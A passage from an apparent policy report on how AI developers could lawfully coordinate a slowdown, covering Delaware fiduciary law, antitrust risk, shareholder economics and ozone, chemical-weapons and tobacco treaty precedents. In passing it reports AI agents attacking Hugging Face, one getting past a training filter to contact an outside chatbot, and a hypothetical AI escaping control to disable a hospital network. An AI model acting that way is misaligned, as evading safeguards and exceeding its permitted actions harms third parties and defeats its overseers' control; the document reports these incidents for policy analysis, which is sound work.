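As far as corporate votes are concerned, a few dozen people at most could therefore commit all five companies to a slowdown. The same structure would prevent outside shareholders from forcing one. Singapore's GIC, for example, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, but four founders could still outvote it.

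Employees have influence because they can leave. Anthropic employees could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, but they may have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee who plans to sell in May has a reason to dislike a pause in April, even if she signed the summer's petition for tools to slow AI down.

### What directors owe shareholders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, their directors have a fiduciary duty to inform themselves before they decide and to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. Under the business judgment rule, judges almost never ask whether a decision was good if the directors did both and acted in good faith.

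The rule protects some quite unprofitable decisions. In the 1960s a shareholder sued the Chicago Cubs baseball team because it refused to install lights and play night games, as every other major league team did. The team's president thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court left the decision to the directors.

Directors can go only so far in putting other aims ahead of shareholders' interests, as a Delaware court explained in 2010 in a case about the classified-advertising website Craigslist. Its founders wanted to protect a community service from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge struck down one of their defences against eBay because directors may not run an ordinary for-profit company with the admitted aim of not increasing its value for shareholders. Directors of an ordinary AI company could probably slow down if they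 said that an accident might ruin it or provoke harsh regulation. Their legal position would be weaker if they said they were sacrificing shareholders' interests for humanity.

Directors can also be sued for ignoring safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety properly, and the case settled for $237.5 million in 2021. An AI company's board that never asked about escaped agents might face a similar suit.

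Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm have more freedom than Boeing because both are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the Delaware statute, a balance is lawful if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A six-month delay for safety tests and a decision to release the model without that delay would both very likely be lawful.

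Only shareholders can sue over how the company strikes this balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of its shares. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million was worth about 20,600 shares. An investor who met this threshold could argue that the company was too slow or too reckless, but would probably lose either way. A member of the public harmed by the company's models could not sue under this law.

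OpenAI is under a stricter rule. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made it promise, as a condition of reorganising, that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The two officials can press OpenAI to keep this promise more directly than any outsider can press Anthropic. A safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation can also stop a release.

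Anthropic's filing warned investors of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reports. Anyone who bought shares after that warning would have a weak case against a pause. A listed company may face a greater legal risk if it promises to be careful and isn't, because federal law lets investors sue over misleading statements.

### Why rivals may not agree on a pace

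A company can slow down alone without breaking competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and cartels that limit output are the classic case. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see a joint slowdown as such an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A company that loses a private suit under the Act must pay three times the damage it caused.

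Good intentions are a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous. Amodei's argument for pacing resembles theirs, although he can point to hundreds of AI systems breaking into someone else's network.

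The European Union also fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to do less for the public, the AI developers say they would do more, but they too would be agreeing with rivals to hold back a better product.

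American lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had made their legal position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety tests that led to slower releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful. Bergmayer's approach looks legally safer, because judges allow restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. But it would also slow the companies less, since they could release a model as soon as it passed the tests.

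Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but they object to a private pact because they say it would make their subscriptions less valuable.

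They will have to prove there was an agreement. Several chief executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Private talks might be better evidence, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies had been discussing safety for weeks.

The developers disagree about whether they need permission to coordinate. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman and his head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the companies could start without one. Both sides may be right, because sharing methods for testing models is fairly safe legally, but agreeing to delay the next model is not.

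### Ways to make an agreement lawful

The companies could register a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts would then weigh the project's benefits against its harms, and a successful plaintiff would recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight call this partial protection. This protection suits a shared safety laboratory much better than a promise to stop training.

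They could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to sue. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but it would not stop the four subscribers, a state attorney general or the European Commission from suing.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger legal protection. It lets the president have officials sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement on AI would need a president who thought the danger was real, and Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

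Congress could pass an exemption, but critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting a cartel, according to Clubic. The suspicion has some basis, because if today's leaders agree to stop and smaller companies have to stop too, the leaders keep their lead. The debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is partly about whether any exemption is necessary, or whether existing law already distinguishes honest safety work from a cartel.

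Companies would be safest legally if a government ordered everyone to slow down. Companies that obey such an order are not conspiring, and the Supreme Court has long allowed rivals to lobby together for a law. A treaty that Congress implemented by statute would protect them in the same way. Developers who wanted to negotiate a slowdown among themselves would therefore probably need governments to make it lawful and binding on newcomers.

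### What a slowdown is worth to different shareholders

A shareholder's interest in a slowdown depends a lot on what else she owns. Suppose a slowdown takes 10 percent, or $140 billion, off the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion. An investor who owns only that company breaks even if the slowdown reduces the chance of losing everything by 10 percentage points. If the chance was below 10 percent to begin with, even eliminating it would not make up for the lost value.

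Now suppose the disaster would wipe out all the world's shares, and that these are worth $140 trillion. An investor who owns a slice of the whole market has a hundred times as much at stake for the same cost, so a reduction of 0.1 points is enough. In each case, the required reduction is the cost divided by the value the disaster would destroy.

| Who pays, and for what | Cost | Value at stake | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
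|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of one company, for its own slowdown | $140 billion | $1.4 trillion | 10 points |
| Owners of the whole market, for one company's slowdown | $140 billion | $140 trillion | 0.1 points |
| Owners of the whole market, for an industry-wide slowdown | $2.5 trillion | $140 trillion | About 1.8 points |

The last row may be the better bargain, even though it looks worse than the one above it. If Anthropic stops while OpenAI continues, the risk may barely fall, so even a 0.1-point reduction could be optimistic. An industry-wide slowdown could plausibly reduce the risk by more than 1.8 points if it is as large as some developers claim. An investor who thinks the total risk is 1 percent should reject the industry-wide slowdown.

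The cost figures are also guesses. If Anthropic slowed down, some of its customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and an investor who owned all three would lose less than $140 billion. But a general slowdown could hurt companies that use AI. If it cut the value of all the world's shares by 3 percent, the cost would be $4.2 trillion and the required reduction would rise to 3 points.

The calculation changes even more if the disaster is less extreme. An AI-assisted attack that destroyed 5 percent of the market's value would cost $7 trillion. To be worthwhile for diversified shareholders, one company's slowdown would then have to reduce the chance of the attack by 2 percentage points, and an industry-wide slowdown by about 36. The argument that these shareholders would want a slowdown therefore relies heavily on the disaster being close to total.

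If everyone died, no shareholders would be left to care about their losses. Thezvi observes that Anthropic's stock and bonds would then perform identically. Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because no trader could collect on a correct prediction. The calculation also leaves out what most people would pay to stay alive for reasons unrelated to their savings.

The investors with the best financial reason to want a slowdown have little control over the developers. Broad funds own class A shares in Anthropic, but all class A holders together have only 49.9 percent of the votes. Amazon has no vote, though it could bear a slowdown fairly easily. At the marketed price range, its stake in Anthropic was worth about 5 percent of Amazon's own value, so a 10 percent fall in Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's shares by about half a percent, leaving aside its cloud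 contracts. The founders have voting control, but most of their wealth is in one company, so they would have to care about something besides money to support a slowdown, which they say they do.

### Anthropic's old promise to pause

Anthropic promised to slow down in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion and did not yet have much to lose. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* by the blogger itbb, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the company's safeguards.

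In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile account, says the company swapped its promise to pause for goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the careless ones would set the pace.

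The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 the company was raising $30 billion in a single round, so a pause would have cost far more. But money may not fully explain the change. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day the Defense Secretary gave Amodei his ultimatum about military uses of Claude, and two days later Amodei gave up a great deal of business rather than accept it. Anthropic seems to find it easier to keep promises about what it will sell than about how fast it will build, perhaps because refusing one customer does not let a rival overtake it.

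### The pauses from July to September

OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Eight days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

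Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

The companies paused unilaterally, without waiting for a waiver. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as undercutting the industry's claim to be in a race it cannot leave. But both companies were mostly reacting to failures in their own systems. Mark Zuckerberg has argued, according to Clubic, that developers will fix misbehaving models because customers won't buy dangerous products. That argument fits this kind of pause well, but it would not apply to a model that behaves well enough to sell and might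 still be dangerous in ways that tests cannot yet detect.

The pauses had little visible financial cost. According to Ryan, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 70 percent in the third quarter, the same quarter as its pauses. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent, and thezvi thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI for other reasons, such as customers' dislike of some of its models. A pause in training would hurt sales later, when the delayed model should have been on the market, so the figures for early 2027 will be more informative. At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at well above its March valuation. Evidently the pauses had not frightened off investors, though an asking price is weaker evidence than a completed sale.

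The training pauses whose length is known also lasted no more than a few weeks. Shelving GPT-6.1 may have cost more, but thezvi was already waiting for version 6.2 by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus. A developer that skips one version and releases the next has only accepted a delay.

### What investors thought of Anthropic's pledge

On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, at just over $97, on a day when US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

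Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the filing also gave investors 93 pages of risks, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. One warning is that an accident at any frontier developer could damage Anthropic through public anger and new regulation, which gives Anthropic's shareholders a financial reason to care about safety at OpenAI.

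The first-day rise is weak evidence that investors would accept a slowdown. Banks often price new shares a little low, so a jump is normal. Investors may also have doubted that the pledge would cost them anything. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

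Anthropic could afford a fairly long pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised about $105 billion for itself in the listing and a private share sale. Over the next 12 months, it must pay $69.8 billion towards its purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing. The money would cover those payments more than three times over, even without any sales. Later payments total more than $800 billion, so the company could pay for a year's pause more easily than for a permanently slower business. Over a single year, fear of falling behind probably constrains the company more than its bills do.

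### What would settle the question

The clearest test would be for a developer to hold back a finished, profitable model for six months while a rival released a similar one. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so an observer could compare how they moved after such a delay was announced with how other AI companies' shares moved. A fall of 2 percent would make the 10 percent cost in the calculation above look too pessimistic. If the shares fell by 40 percent and senior staff began to leave, the founders' control over the votes would matter much less than it appears to.

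The four subscribers' lawsuit may clarify the competition law, especially if the judge rules on whether public support for a slowdown counts as an agreement. Without waiting for a ruling, the companies could send the Justice Department a specific plan, such as a three-month limit on releasing any model that fails a shared test, and ask for a business-review letter. If the department refused, Congress would at least know what kind of exemption it would have to write.

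Outsiders also need to know whether a pause happened. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could check which training runs stopped, for how long, and whether the computers went idle or moved to other work. Without these checks, a company could announce a pause when it had nothing ready to train.

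## How industries have been brought to support agreements, and what that suggests for AI

Chemical companies have backed two treaties that restricted their own business, one to protect the ozone layer and one to ban chemical weapons. Tobacco companies never supported the treaty on smoking, and the governments that wrote it tried to keep them out of policymaking altogether. AI companies could end up in either position, depending partly on what governments offer and threaten.

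### DuPont's change of mind

DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, was also the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators, drive aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists in California suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, then argued against further rules for about a decade. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had reasoned any ozone loss would be gradual, so regulators could wait for better science.

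*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's change of mind to money as well as science. American customers and regulators turned against CFC aerosols in the 1970s, which left American producers with too many factories and weak profits. European producers kept selling theirs, and the Americans lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, so DuPont had seen how a purely national rule could help its rivals. It had also identified several substitutes, but it stopped paying for research on them in the early 1980s because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal.

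In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review and concluded that growing CFC production would cause serious ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. One of them also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Senior managers accepted the review, and that September the company publicly supported international limits.

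By then DuPont could expect to profit from them. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would hardly notice the increase, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. *Du Pont*, a hostile report from Greenpeace, argues that the industry had always planned to control the replacement market. "Always" seems too strong, because DuPont had dropped its research a few years earlier.

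In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century. Smith (1998) describes DuPont as pressing for stronger commitments in this period. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, say the company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and preferred a weakened treaty to a tougher American law. DuPont's support also depended on American officials making sure that the treaty gave European producers no advantage.

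In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and three weeks after the refusal, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its new chemicals, and Congress taxed some of its windfall and restricted some of the substitutes.

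### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol also made it expensive for a country to stay out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Another ban covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members. Taiwan could not join because of its diplomatic status, but it cut its use of CFCs to protect its exports.

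Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They dropped the idea in 1993 because customs officers couldn't tell how a circuit board had been cleaned.

Poorer countries used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators. They got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund. It pays the extra cost of switching from CFCs to something else, including new factory equipment, product redesign, licence fees and training for repair technicians. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined, and both soon did. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants over the next decade. The donors' refusal to make companies license their technology protected DuPont.

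The economist Scott Barrett has used this treaty to explain how trade restrictions can tip countries into joining. Suppose complying would cost a country $6 billion more than it gains, but if it stays out, each member's refusal to trade with it would cost it $1 billion. The country then saves money by joining only if more than six others already have. If a dozen countries are in the same position, the treaty will tend to attract either all of them or none.

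Governments therefore need a way to get past the tipping point together. The Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so a government could sign without fearing that it would be bound alongside only a few others.

Barrett adds that the threat has to be believable. Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, so non-members may expect members to give in. But this ban also stopped CFC factories from moving to non-member countries and taking members' business, which gave members a reason to enforce it. Once every country had joined, members did not need to enforce the ban.

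For AI, the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain might be enough to draw others into an agreement. If they sold chips only to parties to the agreement, India or the United Arab Emirates would probably join. China would be much harder to bring in, because it would give up more by joining and because a chip ban hurts it less each year as Huawei's production grows.

### How chemical companies protected their secrets

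The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Ordinary factories make chemicals that someone could turn into weapons, so inspectors have to visit private companies. American companies worried about losing trade secrets, and about legal liability, trade and cost, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, said there was an unavoidable trade-off between gathering evidence and protecting secrets, but thought companies could reduce the risk by preparing.

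The chemical industry had been preparing for the Chemical Weapons Convention for years. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997 (published as *Chemical Weapons Convention*) that his members had helped develop the rules on inspections and record keeping, then tested them repeatedly in practice. Their first priority was to protect confidential business information.

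An executive from Dixie Chemical, a smaller company, still worried that an inspector could copy its process just by seeing how it arranged its equipment or what temperatures it used. A Commerce Department official answered that the government would first meet with the company to ask what it wanted to hide. They would then negotiate which parts of the plant inspectors could enter and what they could watch.

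The treaty also allows "managed access" during inspections that one member demands of another. The host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It must try to show in some other way that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty.

The burden was light for most companies. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet, says that about 1,800 of the 2,000 affected companies would only have to tick a box about how much they produced. About 140 would probably face routine inspections. The White House was campaigning for the treaty, but Webber gave a similar figure, about 200 plants.

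Staying out of the treaty would also have cost American companies business, because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The association put the sales at risk at $600 million a year. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, which Webber put at $60 billion, so lost trade alone probably does not explain the industry's support. The companies did not make chemical weapons and did not want people to think they did. American law already controlled their exports strictly, and the treaty would put foreign competitors under stricter rules too.

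The Senate approved the treaty nine days after the hearing, but on condition that inspectors could not take samples out of the country for analysis. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other countries can reasonably ask for the same exceptions.

### Why governments shut out the tobacco industry

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 refer to a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health.

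Governments had good evidence that tobacco companies had spent years trying to undermine the World Health Organization's work on tobacco. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 a committee of experts used these documents to expose the companies' efforts, which included paying scientists who hid their ties to the companies.

Under the guidelines, officials should meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should refuse gifts from the industry and legislation it has drafted, and should not accept voluntary codes as a substitute for enforceable rules. The guidelines also apply to state-owned tobacco companies, which matters in China. Public ownership evidently did not remove the conflict of interest there, since the government owns the dominant cigarette maker and its tobacco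 regulator helped negotiate the convention.

A tobacco company can support regulation that suits it. Philip Morris backed a 2009 American law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, including new products and advertising. Smaller rivals called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because strict limits on advertising would help the company that already had the best-known brand.

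| | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a substitute? | Yes, and the large producers expected to earn more from it | Companies didn't need one, because they kept their ordinary products | Nothing that would keep the industry's sales without most of the harm |
| Did competitors face a common rule? | Yes, with extra time for poorer countries | Yes, among members | Mostly within each country |
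| Did outsiders lose markets? | Yes, for CFCs and products containing them | Yes, for certain chemicals | No |
| Was the product itself the harm? | Yes, but customers wanted cold food and didn't care about CFCs | No, only its misuse | Yes |

The last row probably mattered most for tobacco, because the convention succeeds only if the industry sells less. Frontier AI is harder to classify. Most customers use it for harmless work, as they do chemicals, but if the danger comes from building ever more capable models, the developers' main plan for growth is the problem. Governments could reasonably take evidence from AI companies while copying the tobacco rules on disclosing meetings, on gifts and on voluntary codes. The White House Accord would fail the rule on voluntary codes.

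### An example with invented numbers

An agreement can benefit a group of companies and still fail because one of them would lose. Suppose a limit on training would change the value of four businesses as follows, in billions of dollars. The developer saves money on racing its rivals. The chip maker sells fewer chips, and the cloud provider has fewer surprises to plan for. The investor owns shares across the economy and gains from a lower risk of disaster. (To avoid counting anything twice, its figure leaves out its shares in the other three.)

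| | Agreement alone | Others pay the chip maker 9 | Refusing costs the chip maker 12 in lost markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +6 | +3 | +6 |
| Chip maker | −8 | +1 | −8 if it accepts, −12 if it refuses |
| Cloud provider | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Investor | +10 | +5 | +10 |
| Total if all accept | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The group gains 10, but the chip maker loses 8. If nobody can verify the limit without the chip maker's sales records, it can stop the agreement by refusing to provide them, and everyone gets nothing. Any payment above 8 would give it a reason to cooperate. With a payment of 9, it gains 1 and the others are still better off than with no agreement.

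Governments could also close their markets to a chip maker that refused. If exclusion would cost the company 12, it would accept the loss of 8 instead. This approach is cheaper for everyone else, though the chip maker would still have good reason to lobby for repeal.

Threats and payments work better together. If governments could only threaten to close markets worth 5, the chip maker would refuse, because accepting would mean losing 8. Adding a payment of 4 would reduce that loss to 4, which is better than losing 5. The others would pay less than half as much as they would without the threat.

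A real chip maker would not reveal that its loss was 8. The other three gain 18 in total, so it might claim a loss of 17 and hope they believed it.

The result also depends heavily on how much the developer expects to gain by overtaking its rivals, which the agreement would prevent. If it expects another 50 from this, it loses 44 under the agreement and the group loses 40, so no payment among the four could make them all better off. Governments would have to value the public's safety at more than 40 and pay for it, or impose the rule.

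### Equal rules and access to markets

Shares in AI companies or votes for employers and workers in a treaty body could also change what states and companies want, but governments can use the tools below without either.

Applying the same rules to every developer would help those who would be more careful if they didn't expect to lose customers for it. They would need governments' permission to coordinate, or a law that binds them all. Developers would have to run extra tests and release models later, and customers who wanted the next model sooner would have to wait.

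GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a Geneva security institute, finds some overlap already between jurisdictions' approaches to AI. South Korea's rules and a Chinese framework both single out models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP, and a draft bill in Congress would use a similar threshold. New York and China both have rules on reporting serious incidents quickly.

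But equal thresholds can have unequal effects. A rule that started at 10²⁶ would have missed DeepSeek-V3. American developers under such a rule might lose sales, as DuPont did in the 1970s, to foreign rivals that carried on as before. American testing is also still voluntary, which makes it a weak basis for a common rule.

Access to markets gives a company a reason to comply even if it doesn't care about the rule. Governments could allow chip sales only to parties to an agreement, and they could let a developer sell its models only if it passed agreed inspections. A Chinese developer that wanted European customers would then have a reason to admit inspectors. European businesses might lose access to some cheap and capable models, and excluded companies would lose sales.

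A trade ban on AI models could fail in the same way as the idea of banning goods made with CFCs. Officials can block a company from selling a model openly, but they can't tell whether someone abroad used a banned model to write a piece of software. Anyone can also download open weights without going through customs, and China's home market is large enough for its developers to survive without foreign buyers.

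### Paying for verification and for losses

Governments and large customers could offer to buy chips with verification built in. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, suggests supporting such chips through larger procurement markets or joint public and private investment. One of its examples is a chip that reports its location and how its owner uses it.

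Paying a premium for chips with security features would mainly change the interests of chip makers. If buyers paid 5 percent extra for a million chips at $30,000 each, the makers would earn another $1.5 billion. That might well be enough for Nvidia to make location checks standard, but no plausible premium would cover the $54 billion a quarter that a cap on training might cost it. Taxpayers would pay the premium if governments bought the chips, and otherwise cloud customers would. The chips could also prove easy to tamper with, and Chinese buyers would have reason to distrust them at any price.

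A treaty fund might also compensate memory makers for idle factories, or help poorer countries rent computing power from monitored data centres. Paying only the extra cost of compliance, as the Multilateral Fund does, would keep costs down. But donors have given that fund only about $5 billion since 1991, less than a tenth of what Nvidia might lose in one quarter. Richer governments would probably have to pay only the countries and suppliers whose cooperation they couldn't get otherwise.

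Some of the money could come from companies that profit from the agreement. If a cap stopped developers from building better models, the owners of today's best models would face less competition and could charge more. Governments could tax some of that gain, as Congress did with CFCs.

Compensation can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under a United Nations climate scheme, chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as a by-product. The credits were so valuable that some plants appear to have made more of the gas just to destroy it. Similarly, a chip maker that expected compensation for unused factories might build more of them beforehand. Payments should therefore depend on what a company owned before the negotiations began.

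### Liability and insurance

If developers had to pay for the damage their models caused, they would have a financial reason to prevent it, and their investors would ask more about safety. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the developers, who would pay premiums and pass some of the cost on to customers.

American nuclear law gives each reactor owner a financial stake in the safety of the others. Each owner carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI companies would give Google, for example, a direct financial interest in whether xAI was careful.

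But Congress also limited the nuclear companies' liability to roughly that total, so the public carries the risk of any damage beyond that. The same would happen with AI even without a legal limit, because a bankrupt developer can't pay. Insurers also have little experience to help them price the risk of an AI disaster, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Liability would probably work better for break-ins and faulty products than for the catastrophes that worry people most.

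### Inspections that keep secrets

Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept rules giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American developers would probably object too. Managed access could help with both objections, since inspectors can enforce a cap on training by measuring computation, without seeing the weights. To test a finished model, inspectors could bring their questions to a sealed room where the company runs the model, and take away only the results both sides had agreed to share.

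The treaty's members would pay for the inspectors and secure rooms, and companies would have to spare some of their best engineers.

The chemical precedent may be too reassuring, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product, while someone who learns the temperature of a reaction still has to build a factory. A company could also conceal a forbidden training run by invoking its right to keep some things hidden. American and Chinese companies could start by testing the procedures on old models that matter little to either side, and invite specialists to try to steal the secrets and hide a violation.

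### Agreeing in advance what follows a crisis

Governments may reject all these tools until there is a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may be possible only then, and want governments to prepare by drafting a treaty now for later use. Its purpose and main duties would be fixed, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis. One example of early drafting is an American amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. The draft was ready years before governments adopted an amendment on these chemicals in 2016.

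They also recommend some practical preparations:

- Governments agree on red lines, and on trigger conditions that automatically activate emergency powers under the supervision of courts and parliaments.
- AI safety institutes get formal duties in a crisis and host teams of experts who can respond across borders.
- Companies build in ways to stop dangerous outputs or shut a system down, and agree on protocols that take priority over competition during an emergency.

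A trigger could require every party to suspend large training runs for 30 days if an AI system gets out of its developer's control and disables a hospital network, while a joint team investigates. Companies might accept this more readily than a cap today, because none of them expects to cause the accident. Governments would pay for the teams, and developers and their customers would bear the cost of any suspension.

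The plan could fail if governments disagreed about what had happened. Covid-19 hurt every major country, but governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and ended up with weak international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues think agreement is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well, and governments tightened banking rules and created the Financial Stability Board.

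The Hugging Face attack came four months after the paper. The cause was reasonably clear, but the victim was one American company and the agents belonged to another, so Beijing could treat it as an American problem. Companies paused for a few weeks, and the White House got a voluntary accord. A crisis that frightened both the American and Chinese governments might prompt more action, but it might also do damage that no agreement could repair.

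### Where the comparisons break down

AI has no evident equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals. Customers could use existing models for many tasks, but a developer that wants to build a more capable model has no safer product to sell instead. That could change if one company found a reliably safe training method that rivals had to license, since it would then have a strong reason to support banning other methods.

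DuPont also made little money on the product it was giving up. AI chips are hugely profitable, and developers hope to earn far more than they do now if they reach AGI first. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the ozone treaty was a poor model for climate change, because the costs of preventing climate change would be concentrated and the benefits widely spread. A cap on training has the same problem, because a few companies would lose a great deal while the benefit would go to billions of people, most of whom don't lobby.

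The military rivalry is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Congress had voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons and start destroying the old ones, so the treaty mostly required other countries to do the same. Neither the United States nor China has made a similar decision about frontier AI, and neither could easily give up a model that finds weaknesses in the other's networks. Compensation that might satisfy a chip maker for lost sales probably won't satisfy a defence ministry that expects to lose a war.

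These tools are therefore more promising for incident reporting, chip tracking and inspections than for a cap on training. Those three measures cost companies less, and private chemical plants already operate under foreign inspection.

### Signs that incentives are working

A company's praise for regulation is weak evidence of its commitment, since it may expect the rule to hurt its rivals more. A company would give better evidence by supporting a binding rule that clearly reduced its own sales, and by continuing to support that rule after a competitor released a stronger model.

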